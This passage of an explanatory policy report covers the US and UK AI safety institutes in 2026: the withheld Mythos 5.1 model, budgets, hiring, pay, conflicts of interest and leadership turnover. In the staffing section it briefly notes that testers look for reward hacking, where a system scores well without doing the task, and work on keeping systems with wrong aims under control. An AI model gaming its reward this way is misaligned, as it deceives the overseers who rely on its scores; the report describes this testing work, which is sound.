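Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026 and offered it only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute for testing, although American testing bodies had received it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never left the institute out before.

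In a brief public explanation, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to others at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It did not say who had decided on the restriction.

The British government did not explain it either. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about the report in the Commons. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but said it could also help keep people safer and that the AI minister now sat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office said that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week. This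 reply was fair about the institute's general standing but didn't answer the question about Mythos.

Others were more worried. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

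On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to a different outlet, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

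The security argument has some force. If a new model can find weaknesses in government computers, the government that learns of this first gains time to repair them, and each extra organisation with early access adds to the risk that the model or its findings will leak. But Britain is a close intelligence partner, and its institute was supposed to help the Americans test these models under the 2024 agreements. A second team might also find a dangerous fault that the first missed. The US could have secured its own systems first and still given the British testers the model before launch.

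The claim that this was the policy for "every new frontier model" also needs some qualification. GPT-6 Astra came out only days after Mythos 5.1, and the UK institute had tested Astra before its release. That is consistent with the policy if American testers had finished with Astra first. Otherwise, the White House was applying the policy less evenly than the official suggested.

How far the request reached is also uncertain. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treated the Opus launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared, so the case of Mythos 5.1 is much better established.

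The June export licences were no longer in force at the time of the September refusal, so they can't have been a direct legal obstacle, but they may well have affected Anthropic's judgement. The company had seen the government shut off its best models abroad, and it was preparing for a public listing that could value it at $2 trillion. It had little to gain from defying a White House request for the sake of a foreign tester that could not penalise it. Anthropic has not given the licences as a reason, so this is an inference from its incentives. Most likely, the White House asked and Anthropic agreed, but the company's own caution about a model with relaxed safeguards may have contributed.

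The hold did not last long. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its access to models before release, and said that Britain had worked closely with the US to secure this. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. Narayan credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, though it is not clear whether this included Mythos 5.1.

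In their University of Surrey paper in August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski had recommended that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments and stop relying on commercial contracts. Narayan's deal was a step in that direction, since it was with the government that had imposed the hold. But a guarantee from Washington lasts only as long as the US government wants to keep it. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country dependent on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

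## Budgets and who controls them

Testing a model takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. Congress sets the US institute's budget for this work one year at a time, at about $10 million. The British Treasury set the UK institute's budget for several years at once, at roughly £60 million a year, and the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. AI companies also contribute, mostly by letting the testers use their models.

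### How Congress funds the US institute

Congress funds NIST through one annual law covering commerce, justice and science, and divides the money among three accounts (House Science Committee, 2026). The AI safety institute has no account of its own and gets its share from the one for laboratory programmes.

NIST's budget process takes well over a year. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit its own priorities and passes it to the White House budget office. That office adjusts it again, and the president sends Congress a budget for the whole government. The House and Senate each write a bill, negotiators agree on one version and the president signs it. Executive branch officials then review NIST's plan for spending the money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows three budget years overlapping in June 2026, when NIST was spending its 2026 money,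 Congress was debating the 2027 budget and officials were preparing the 2028 request.

The U.S. Congress can fund NIST without mentioning the institute, which leaves NIST and its superiors to decide how much the institute gets. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress included an instruction about the institute in an explanatory statement rather than in the law itself. An explanatory statement tells agencies how to divide their money. The act gives this one the same effect as the statement that House and Senate negotiators normally attach to a joint bill. Agencies usually follow such statements because the same committees will write their next budget.

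Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, but only "up to $10,000,000" on expanding that work through the institute, according to the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ, a publication on federal spending. The institute's figure has hardly changed since March 2024, when it first received $10 million. The members of Congress who write the spending bills turned down the Biden administration's request for more.

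The Trump administration has also asked for more money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the institute's existing budget at $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal gave the new total as $28 million, probably because they counted the full $17 million rise in NIST's AI budget, about $1 million of which is an adjustment for inflation.

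This was the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that drop comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had added, so the cut is less severe than it looks. But the request would also cut NIST's biotechnology research by 35%, which fits poorly with a plan to test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

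The White House can also use the request to steer the institute. Of the extra money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST would create 34 posts, but pay and benefits make up only about a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go on contracts, services and equipment. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money, compared with four without it.

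### What a yearly budget does to hiring

Congress did not finish the 2026 budget until January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. The 2027 budget was also late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. At that point, a stopgap law was funding agencies until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

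A stopgap normally continues the previous year's funding and delays new plans, so the institute's managers might be unable to offer anyone the 34 new posts in the president's request. If the money arrives in January, they have about nine months to recruit before the next budget year begins, with no guarantee that Congress will keep funding the posts. NIST's request allows for slow hiring by budgeting for only 25 full years of work across the 34 posts.

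Money that Congress approves may not reach the institute quickly. The foundation, which campaigns for science funding, warns that the administration may delay or redirect research money. It also reports that some members of Congress are worried about agencies failing to spend what they receive. According to NIST's own figures, Congress gave the agency $51 million for AI work in 2025, but NIST committed only $38 million of it that year. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, more than the $56 million it received in new funding. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't prove that the institute underspent, but they suggest that a larger appropriation would not immediately lead to more tests.

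One possible advantage of the slow process is that the president cannot cut the budget alone. House appropriators proposed $1.3 billion for NIST, far above the request, but the extra would go to a manufacturing programme and local projects. They proposed $725 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the president had asked for. The foundation says the Senate bill keeps most civilian research closer to 2026 levels.

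Some members of Congress also want to write a larger sum into law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits spending but doesn't supply the money, so appropriators could still give less. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. That seems fair, since the cost depends on how many models the institute tests and how thoroughly, and Congress hasn't decided either.

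### How Britain funds its institute

Britain sets departmental budgets in spending reviews that cover several years. Each department submits a bid to the Treasury (the finance ministry) and negotiates with it. The chancellor of the exchequer, who runs the Treasury, then announces the results, and each department divides its total among its units. Members of Parliament vote on the money every year, but they vote on each department's budget as a whole and almost never change the figures. Between reviews, the chancellor can add or remove money at the annual Budget.

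The institute's initial funding was its forerunner's £100 million, which Araujo and colleagues listed in 2024 as funding until 2030. In the June 2025 spending review, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The institute's annual budget depends on how many years the £240 million covers. UKRI, the public research funder, received its settlement for the four years from 2026 to 2030, according to a government statement reproduced by UKPOL, an archive of political documents. If the institute's money covers the same period, it comes to £60 million a year.

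The institute's £120 million top-up came with the Budget of 28 October 2026, though the government had announced it five days earlier. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the amount to $161 million. It is unclear how many years the money covers.

The institute's money was part of a larger package. The security items in it, as listed in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), were:

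| Security item, October 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million fund for British companies | £60 million |

Other items, such as a fund for British AI companies and a chip-design academy, bring the sum to £621 million, although the government did not present that figure as a total.

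A multi-year settlement makes planning much easier, because the institute's director can start a three-year research project, or hire a specialist to lead one, knowing roughly how much money will be there in the final year. But the Treasury has to guess the cost of testing models that don't exist yet. The 2026 top-up suggests it guessed too low, or that ministers became more worried.

The settlement is also only a political promise. A chancellor could cut the institute's budget without winning over two committees in two chambers, which an American president would have to do. So far this flexibility has helped the institute. Burnham closed its old department about a year after the spending review, but then gave the institute more money.

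### Comparing the budgets

The Associated Press story that ABC News published in November 2026 put the US institute's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The British figures are consistent with that ratio. The £240 million total divided by four is £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million at the exchange rate that Hürriyet Daily News used, about $1.34 to the pound.

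The table does the same for other countries, using rough exchange rates of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, 66 to the Australian dollar, 77 to the Singapore dollar, 1,400 won or 90 rupees to the US dollar, and $1.16 to the euro.

| Institute | Announced money | Period | Approximate US dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million, before the 2026 top-up | Four years, if it matches other research money | $80 million |
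| United States | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | $10 million |
| South Korea | 10–20 billion won (tentative) | Each year | $7–14 million |
| Singapore | S$10 million | Each year | $8 million |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years | $7 million |
| Australia | A$29.9 million | Four years | $5 million |
| India | 200 million rupees | Initial budget | $2 million, if it lasts one year |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up money | No yearly figure; $54 million in all |

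Araujo and colleagues could not find clear figures for Japan or France.

Britain is the exception by this measure. The US institute's budget is close to those of its counterparts in South Korea, Singapore and Canada, although it has more to test domestically because most of the leading AI companies are American.

The one-eighth figure is already going out of date. If Britain spread its extra £120 million over four years, its institute would have about $121 million a year, and the American budget would equal one-twelfth of that. If Congress then granted the full $27 million, the American budget would be between a fifth and a quarter of the British one.

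The budgets also pay for different things, but this explains little of the gap between them. The UK's AI Security Institute passes some of its money to outside scientists. It reports more than £15 million in grant funding, and in March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under the institute for research on AI security. Even if the institute had given away the whole £15 million in a single year, it would have had about $60 million left, six times the American budget.

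NIST's other AI work matters more. The institute is part of NIST, which received $56 million for AI in 2026, and its testers can presumably use some of what their colleagues produce. Counting all of that money would bring the American total to about 70% of the British one, but it would overstate the American effort, because much of NIST's AI work is on general measurement and standards, and Britain gave its standards work to a separate body.

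Borrowed staff and computing are harder to count. The American agencies that lend specialists to the TRAINS taskforce presumably still pay them. Governments can also fund computers separately. In the spending review that gave the UK institute £240 million, the government also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University. If an institute's researchers use a national machine like that, its cost may be in another organisation's budget.

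Set-up money also makes the smaller budgets hard to interpret. Araujo and colleagues list $37 million for Singapore's centre in 2022, about S$50 million at the time. That equals five years at S$10 million, so the two Singapore figures may well describe the same money. The EU's €46.5 million is a poor guide to what the AI Office spends now, and the office also has a law to enforce.

The Associated Press figure is therefore correct for the two institutes' own budgets before the British top-up. The gap in actual testing is probably smaller, but closing it would take a lot of outside help.

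### Support in kind from AI companies

Companies also support the testers in ways other than money, most importantly by giving them access to models before release. This access doesn't appear in any of the budgets above, and it is hard to price because nobody sells unreleased models to the public.

In Britain's October 2026 package, OpenAI promised the AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, which are prepaid allowances for using its systems, along with trusted access to relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. These are resources and services, not cash grants, according to EconoTimes. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research will also work with the lab.

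The lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, has its own £100 million of public money. If both companies gave the full amount, they would supply two-thirds of its resources, counting credits at face value. The real share is probably lower, because companies tend to value credits at the price they charge customers, which is more than the credits cost to provide.

Araujo and colleagues raised the worry that, in voluntary testing generally, an institute will go easy on companies whose help it needs. Gifts of credits add to that worry. A researcher with free credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models has a reason to study those and neglect a rival's model that costs money to run. A company can also decline to renew its gift after an embarrassing report, and the researchers would know this while writing the report.

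The pledges go to the lab, not to the institute that tests the companies' models. The public still pays for the institute, so a harsh test result would not directly threaten testers' salaries. This separation is useful but incomplete, because the same ministers are responsible for the government's dealings with both companies and would not want to lose £200 million of support.

Another reply is that outside testers can't avoid some dependence, because only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model. Many regulators are also funded by fees from the industries they supervise, and few people conclude that those regulators are worthless. But such fees are usually compulsory, so a bank can't stop paying its regulator after a bad inspection, whereas an AI company can withdraw a voluntary gift.

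The worry seems more serious for access than for credits. The government could buy credits itself if it had to, and the £120 million it found for the institute is more than either company pledged to the lab. But the UK institute could not have obtained Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 even with a larger budget.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and backing, ABC News reported. The company may want a competent tester, or it may prefer a well-funded voluntary body to a regulator. Either way, the money would come from Congress, and OpenAI could not withdraw it after a bad test result.

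## Technical staff: hiring, pay, departures and conflicts of interest

An AI safety institute needs staff who can test frontier models and interpret the results. Few people can do this, and the companies whose models they would test can pay them several times what a government can.

### How many people, and what they do

In May 2026 The New York Times put the UK AI Security Institute at roughly 100 employees. That is probably a little low, because the institute counts more than 100 technical staff and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. In a 2026 estimate of what a larger US institute would cost, the American think tank IFP assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, roughly the British ratio. At that ratio, the UK institute would have about 110 to 120 people.

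The US institute had about a dozen staff in late 2024, and NIST's careers page gives no current number. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American one in July 2026, which would put the American one below 40. Its funding suggests a similar size. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so the $10 million from Congress would pay for 28 people if spent on nothing else. A loan from a government technology fund brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, enough for 42. Allowing for computing and contracts, a reasonable guess is about 30 staff. NIST's 2026 budget had 93 AI posts, but they cover all of the agency's AI work.

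The table matches the six American teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* with their nearest British counterparts, most of them listed in the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* in October 2026.

| Work | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Testing hacking ability | Cyber | Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team |
| Testing knowledge of chemistry and biology | Chem/Bio | Chem/Bio |
| Attacking AI systems to find weaknesses | Agent Security | Red Team |
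| Studying AI's effects on its users | Applied Systems | Human Influence |
| Comparing American and foreign models | Frontier Assessment | None listed |
| Making models behave as intended | None listed | Alignment |
| Guidance and relations with companies | Partnerships | Policy and strategy teams |

The American and British teams match only roughly. The American Applied Systems team mostly measures how much AI helps people with real work, while the British Human Influence team studies whether AI can change what people think. The Agent Security team also looks for reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. British researchers would probably count that as alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. These researchers also work on control, or keeping a system in check even if its aims are somewhat wrong.

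Much of an evaluation engineer's work doesn't show in the final score. A model's performance depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task, so engineers try several versions to find the model's best performance. They then read the transcripts. IFP describes evaluators going through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

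### Routes into the institutes

The US institute's main way to speed up federal hiring is direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some steps when it has a severe shortage of candidates. In a job advertisement for the Frontier Assessment team, NIST said managers would not rank applicants or give veterans their usual preference. Applicants needed at least a year of specialised experience, and a degree could not replace it. This suits a young field; Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the UK institute, was 25 in May 2026.

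The advertised job was temporary, though NIST could extend it to as long as four years without another competition. It could also begin with a one-year trial, after which the employee loses the job unless the government certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". A tester can therefore lose the job because a manager forgets the paperwork or a superior won't sign it, without anyone having to show that the work was poor.

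People can also work with the institute without becoming permanent employees:

- **Secondments.** Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some other outside bodies can lend staff to a federal agency. Other agencies can also lend their own people.
- **Fellowships.** The Applied Systems team takes researchers through a National Academies programme with application rounds in February and August.
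- **Guest researchers.** NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers these arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs.
- **Contractors.** IFP's cost model sets aside a sum equal to 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, to bring in specialists the institute doesn't need all year.

IFP considers borrowed staff a stopgap. That seems right, because a university researcher on loan can build a good test, but someone has to maintain it after the loan ends.

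The American institute employs only US citizens. The British one recruits more widely, and Davies is an American who turned down a technology job in San Francisco to work there. But foreign recruits can struggle to get security clearance, which requires a background check and is needed to see secret material. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interviewee named Wallich points out that long and restrictive checks can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

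On 30 September 2026, all six American teams were closed to new applicants. NIST gave no reason, but the budget year ended that day and Congress had not passed the next budget, which may explain it. In October, the British institute listed eight openings, four of which were only invitations to express interest rather than particular jobs.

### Pay

| Job or limit | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| US institute, job advertised in December 2025 | $120,579 to $195,200 |
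| Top of NIST's ordinary pay bands, 2026 | $197,200 |
| Approximate top of federal pay scales | $250,000 |
| UK institute, maximum below senior leaders, 2026 | £145,000 (about $195,000) |

NIST has its own pay bands, which give managers more freedom than the general federal scale, but the maximum pay is about the same. The maximum advertised in NIST (2025) equals the top of the general scale for Washington that year, and the maximum in the NIST (2026) pay table is $2,000 higher. Agencies can pay senior scientists more under special rules, and IFP thinks the institute would need those rules for its team leaders. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000 and calls that a fraction of what industry offers even to median AI talent.

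Maximum pay for an ordinary specialist is almost the same at the two institutes, so it doesn't explain why Britain's has more staff.

The New York Times reported that many of the UK institute's staff turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. Such a package is worth at least $2 million. If that is one year's pay, it is ten times the top British or American salary of about $200,000. If the company spreads it over four years, it comes to $500,000 a year, about two and a half times that salary. These offers go to people whom companies especially want, so they overstate the pay gap for a typical engineer. But even $500,000 is twice the federal maximum of $250,000, so special pay rules would not close the gap.

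Governments have mostly stopped trying to match these offers and instead ask people to come for a few years. Some British staff describe their work as a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the same phrase at a House hearing in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). He said the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the institute needed more resources to recruit talented people for such tours.

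A short stay makes both the pay cut and the frustrations of the civil service easier to bear. Wallich names rigid promotion structures as one such frustration in Britain. But short stays also mean that the institute has to keep replacing staff.

### Departures

If every member of a 30-person institute stayed for four years, seven or eight would leave each year as planned. Managers know when these departures are coming and can have each person train a successor, if they are allowed to hire one. A dismissal or sudden resignation does more harm because the person's knowledge of unfinished tests may be lost.

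The largest wave of unplanned departures across the American government came in 2025, when the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. It began with probationary employees, who were new to their jobs and had less protection against dismissal. The US institute was vulnerable because it was little more than a year old and nearly all its staff were new.

NIST's budget gives staffing figures for its laboratories but not for the institute alone. Posts in the laboratory account fell 8%, from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Basic measurement lost 9% of its posts, while the part that covers the priority subjects of AI, quantum science and biotechnology lost 3%, or 12 of 385.

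Removing a post from the staffing plan, however, doesn't mean that anyone lost a job, because the post may have been empty. The amount of work people did is more revealing. In 2025 the AI, quantum and biotechnology staff did the equivalent of 319 full years of work, 17% less than their 385 posts would have supplied. Some shortfall is normal because people come and go during the year, but this one was about twice the 8% or so that NIST planned for in 2026. The gap is consistent with many people leaving or managers being unable to replace them, but the figures don't distinguish dismissals from resignations and vacancies. They are also weak evidence about the institute itself, which was a small part of the group.

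In November 2026 an Associated Press story on ABC News said that the institute "has experienced departures", but gave no number. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety since April 2024, was a prominent one. He had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), he announced that he was again ARC's executive director and would spend most of the next six months on its research. He planned to keep spending some time advising governments and AI developers, and in September he was still a senior technical adviser at NIST, so the institute still had his advice but much less of his time.

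Reuters reported in October that the White House planned to move three senior officials out of the institute. If the plan goes ahead, it will be another unplanned loss. The three would still work for the government, but the institute would lose about a tenth of its 30-person staff and probably more than a tenth of its experience.

The British institute's losses are harder to judge. The closest thing to a vacancy count is its job board, which lists four specific openings, few for an organisation with more than 100 technical staff. But one advertisement can fill several posts, and managers don't always advertise a gap. One of the October invitations was for the job of research director, so at least one senior post may soon change hands.

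### The conflict-of-interest problem

An institute can go easy on companies because it needs their cooperation, but its individual testers may also have personal reasons to do so. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing a frontier model well takes rare skills, and many of the people who have them learned them at the companies that build such models.
2. Those companies pay partly in shares, so recruits often own part of a company whose models they would test.
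3. Institute jobs are short and pay less, so many testers will later want to work for one of those companies.
4. Testers have to use their judgement, for example about how long to keep attacking a safeguard or how serious a fault is.
5. Therefore, some of the people best able to test a model have a personal reason to go easy on it, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if they did.

The claim about skills describes much of the UK institute's leadership. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, whom the government appointed vice-chair in September 2026, once led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, whom the institute lists as chief scientist and research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The claim is less true of hackers and biologists, because governments already employ them. Hardly anyone outside the companies has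 helped to train a frontier model, so people with that experience are the hardest to find elsewhere.

Shares in AI companies can be worth a great deal. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the UK institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion soon. At that valuation, a $10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth $2.25 million, or less if the company had issued new shares since. People with that much money in a company should not decide whether its next model is too dangerous to launch.

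The hope of a future job has less predictable effects. A tester might not want to embarrass a possible employer. But finding a serious fault is also a good way for testers to show that company their skill, so the hope of a job could make some of them tougher.

There is some evidence against simple favouritism. Former OpenAI staff hold senior posts at the UK institute, but Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities the institute found. However, these lists can't include faults that a tester chose not to look for.

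### Safeguards and their costs

Governments have four main ways to deal with these conflicts, and each leaves something out.

Disclosure is the mildest safeguard against conflicts of interest. A recruit to the advertised American job must file a financial report within 30 days of starting and again every year. Officials can use the report to spot a conflict, but it is confidential, so the public can't check whether they did.

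Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake after joining the UK institute. He called the choice "expensive" and said it was not trivial for somebody with a mortgage. Divestment removes the direct financial interest, but it doesn't address conflicts that arise from old friendships or future jobs.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. OpenAI announced that, at NIST, he would recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from model evaluations. His recusal deals with the obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's best-qualified advisers away from the institute's main job. Recusals can leave any small institute short of staff. If an institute has 30 people in six teams, a single recusal can remove about a fifth of a team from a test.

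A cooling-off period restricts what officials may do after they leave, for instance by temporarily barring them from certain work for companies they dealt with. It is the only one of the four measures aimed at conflicts of interest that arise when officials hope for a future job.

The usual objection to strict conflict-of-interest rules is that they would leave too few applicants. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in experts quickly during an AI emergency, describes the rules as having a vital purpose but being a steep barrier for people from industry. Selling shares is unattractive to people who will serve only briefly, and restrictions after service could interfere with their careers long after they leave.

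This objection is much stronger against long cooling-off periods than against divestment. An engineer who sells shares gives up future gains but keeps the money from the sale, and the public gets a tester with no financial stake in the result. A long ban on working for AI companies would be harder to accept, because engineers can afford a period in government partly because they can return to a well-paid job. Both institutes have hired senior people from the companies, so the existing rules don't deter everyone, but it is unknown how many good candidates never applied because of them.

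Appointees who follow all the rules may still face opposition. In 2024, according to news reports, some NIST staff threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risk. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of the US institute after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Such cases may deter more applicants from AI companies than the ethics rules do, because an engineer can sell shares before joining but can't change a past employer.

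## How heads are appointed and how often they have changed

The Commerce Department can appoint or replace the head of the US institute without anyone's permission, which is why it could drop Burns within days. Britain gives the equivalent job to civil servants, whom ministers can't simply dismiss. From November 2023 to November 2026, the US institute had a permanent head about 41% of the time and the British one probably had one for most of that period, but both have lost about the same number of directors.

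### Who chooses the heads and who can remove them

| Post | Who chooses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the US institute | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary and, by several accounts, the White House |
| Director of NIST | President, with the Senate's consent | President |
| Directors of the UK institute | Senior officials, normally after a competition | Senior officials, under employment rules |
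| Chair and vice-chair of the UK institute | Ministers | Ministers |
| UK minister for AI | Prime minister | Prime minister |

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly as the American institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer in the department's announcement *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The Senate did not vote on either appointment. Because no statute establishes the institute, no law sets the director's term or qualifications, and any later secretary can choose someone else just as quickly.

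The rules are stricter one level up, where the president nominates the director of NIST and the Senate has to confirm the nominee. The president can dismiss the director without the Senate's approval.

Confirmation also takes time. Laurie Locascio, the NIST director under Biden, left in January 2025 to run a non-profit standards organisation. Craig Burkhardt, whom the White House had appointed deputy director, became acting director. According to Axios (2025), he could serve for 210 days, until roughly August 2025. But the law on vacancies allows longer service in some cases, such as while the Senate considers a nominee, and according to the Commerce Department's *Craig Burkhardt*, he served until a new director took the oath. The new director did so on 30 June 2026.

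The time limit on acting officials applies only to posts that need Senate confirmation. No similar limit applies to the institute's director, so the Commerce Department can leave an acting head in charge indefinitely.

The directors of Britain's institute are career civil servants, hired on merit, who normally stay when the government changes. Departments must usually fill such jobs by open competition, though the rules allow some temporary appointments without one. A minister who loses confidence in a director can complain to the department's top official, who might move the director to another job. The official can refuse, and the process is slower than an American dismissal.

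Ministers bring in the chair and vice-chair to give strategic advice and deal with outsiders, while the directors manage the staff and the money. The chair has much less protection than a civil servant, but losing a chair would disrupt the institute's daily work less than losing a director.

Other countries mostly keep the choice of head away from elected politicians:

- **Japan.** The institute's host agency employs its executive director. The first, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan in 2024.
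- **South Korea.** The first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a university professor. The director answers to the president of the host research body.
- **Canada.** The institute is part of the industry ministry, so its managers are public servants. A research charity, CIFAR, runs part of its research programme and chooses the scientists who lead it.
- **Australia.** The head is an official in the industry department and comes under the ordinary public service rules on hiring and dismissal.

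A new minister in any of these four countries could still cut the institute's budget or change its mandate, but replacing its head within a week would be much harder than in the United States.

### What counts as a change of leadership

News reports often call an institute "leaderless", which can mean several things. A departure is when the head leaves, and a vacancy is the period when nobody holds the permanent post. An acting head runs the institute during a vacancy, so the post can be vacant while somebody is clearly in charge.

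Dual office means holding two posts at once. Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser for about a year. A change of political superior means that a new president, prime minister or minister oversees the institute, though the institute's head may well stay.

These events often happen together. In early 2025 the US institute came under a new political superior on 20 January, its head left on 5 February, and the post then stayed vacant for a long time. If the institute's work suffered that spring, it would be hard to tell which of the three was the cause.

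### The American record

| Dates | Head of the US institute | Status | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to February 2024 | None named | Institute being set up | |
| 7 February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Permanent | None reported |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | None announced | Vacant, perhaps with an acting head | |
| Four days in April 2026 | Collin Burns | Chosen, then dropped | Officially a change of direction; reportedly his work for Anthropic |
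| Late April to 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall | Director, later described as temporary | None given |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman | Acting, while also running NIST | |

**Elizabeth Kelly** was a special assistant to Biden for economic policy when she became director. She announced her departure on LinkedIn a year later, 16 days after Trump took office. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) gives no reason for her departure. She wrote that the institute's future was "bright" and did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Senior people from one president's staff usually leave when the other party wins, so her departure needs less explanation than the failure to replace her for more than a year.

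It is unclear who ran the institute after Kelly. In June 2025 NIST showed its outside advisers a slide of leadership changes that listed seven people, six of them in acting roles, including the heads of finance and legal affairs. The next slide gave the institute's new name but no director. The empty post was therefore part of a wider problem at NIST and is weak evidence that the administration was trying to harm the institute in particular.

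The situation looked much the same nine months later, when NIST (2026) listed Andrew Kane, the institute's chief of staff, to introduce it at a briefing on 27 March 2026. A chief of staff normally organises a director's office. Kane may have been running the institute, or he may just have been the most senior person available that day.

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. There are two accounts of how he lost the job as head. In the Commerce Department's version, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 23 April in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department had chosen Burns but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

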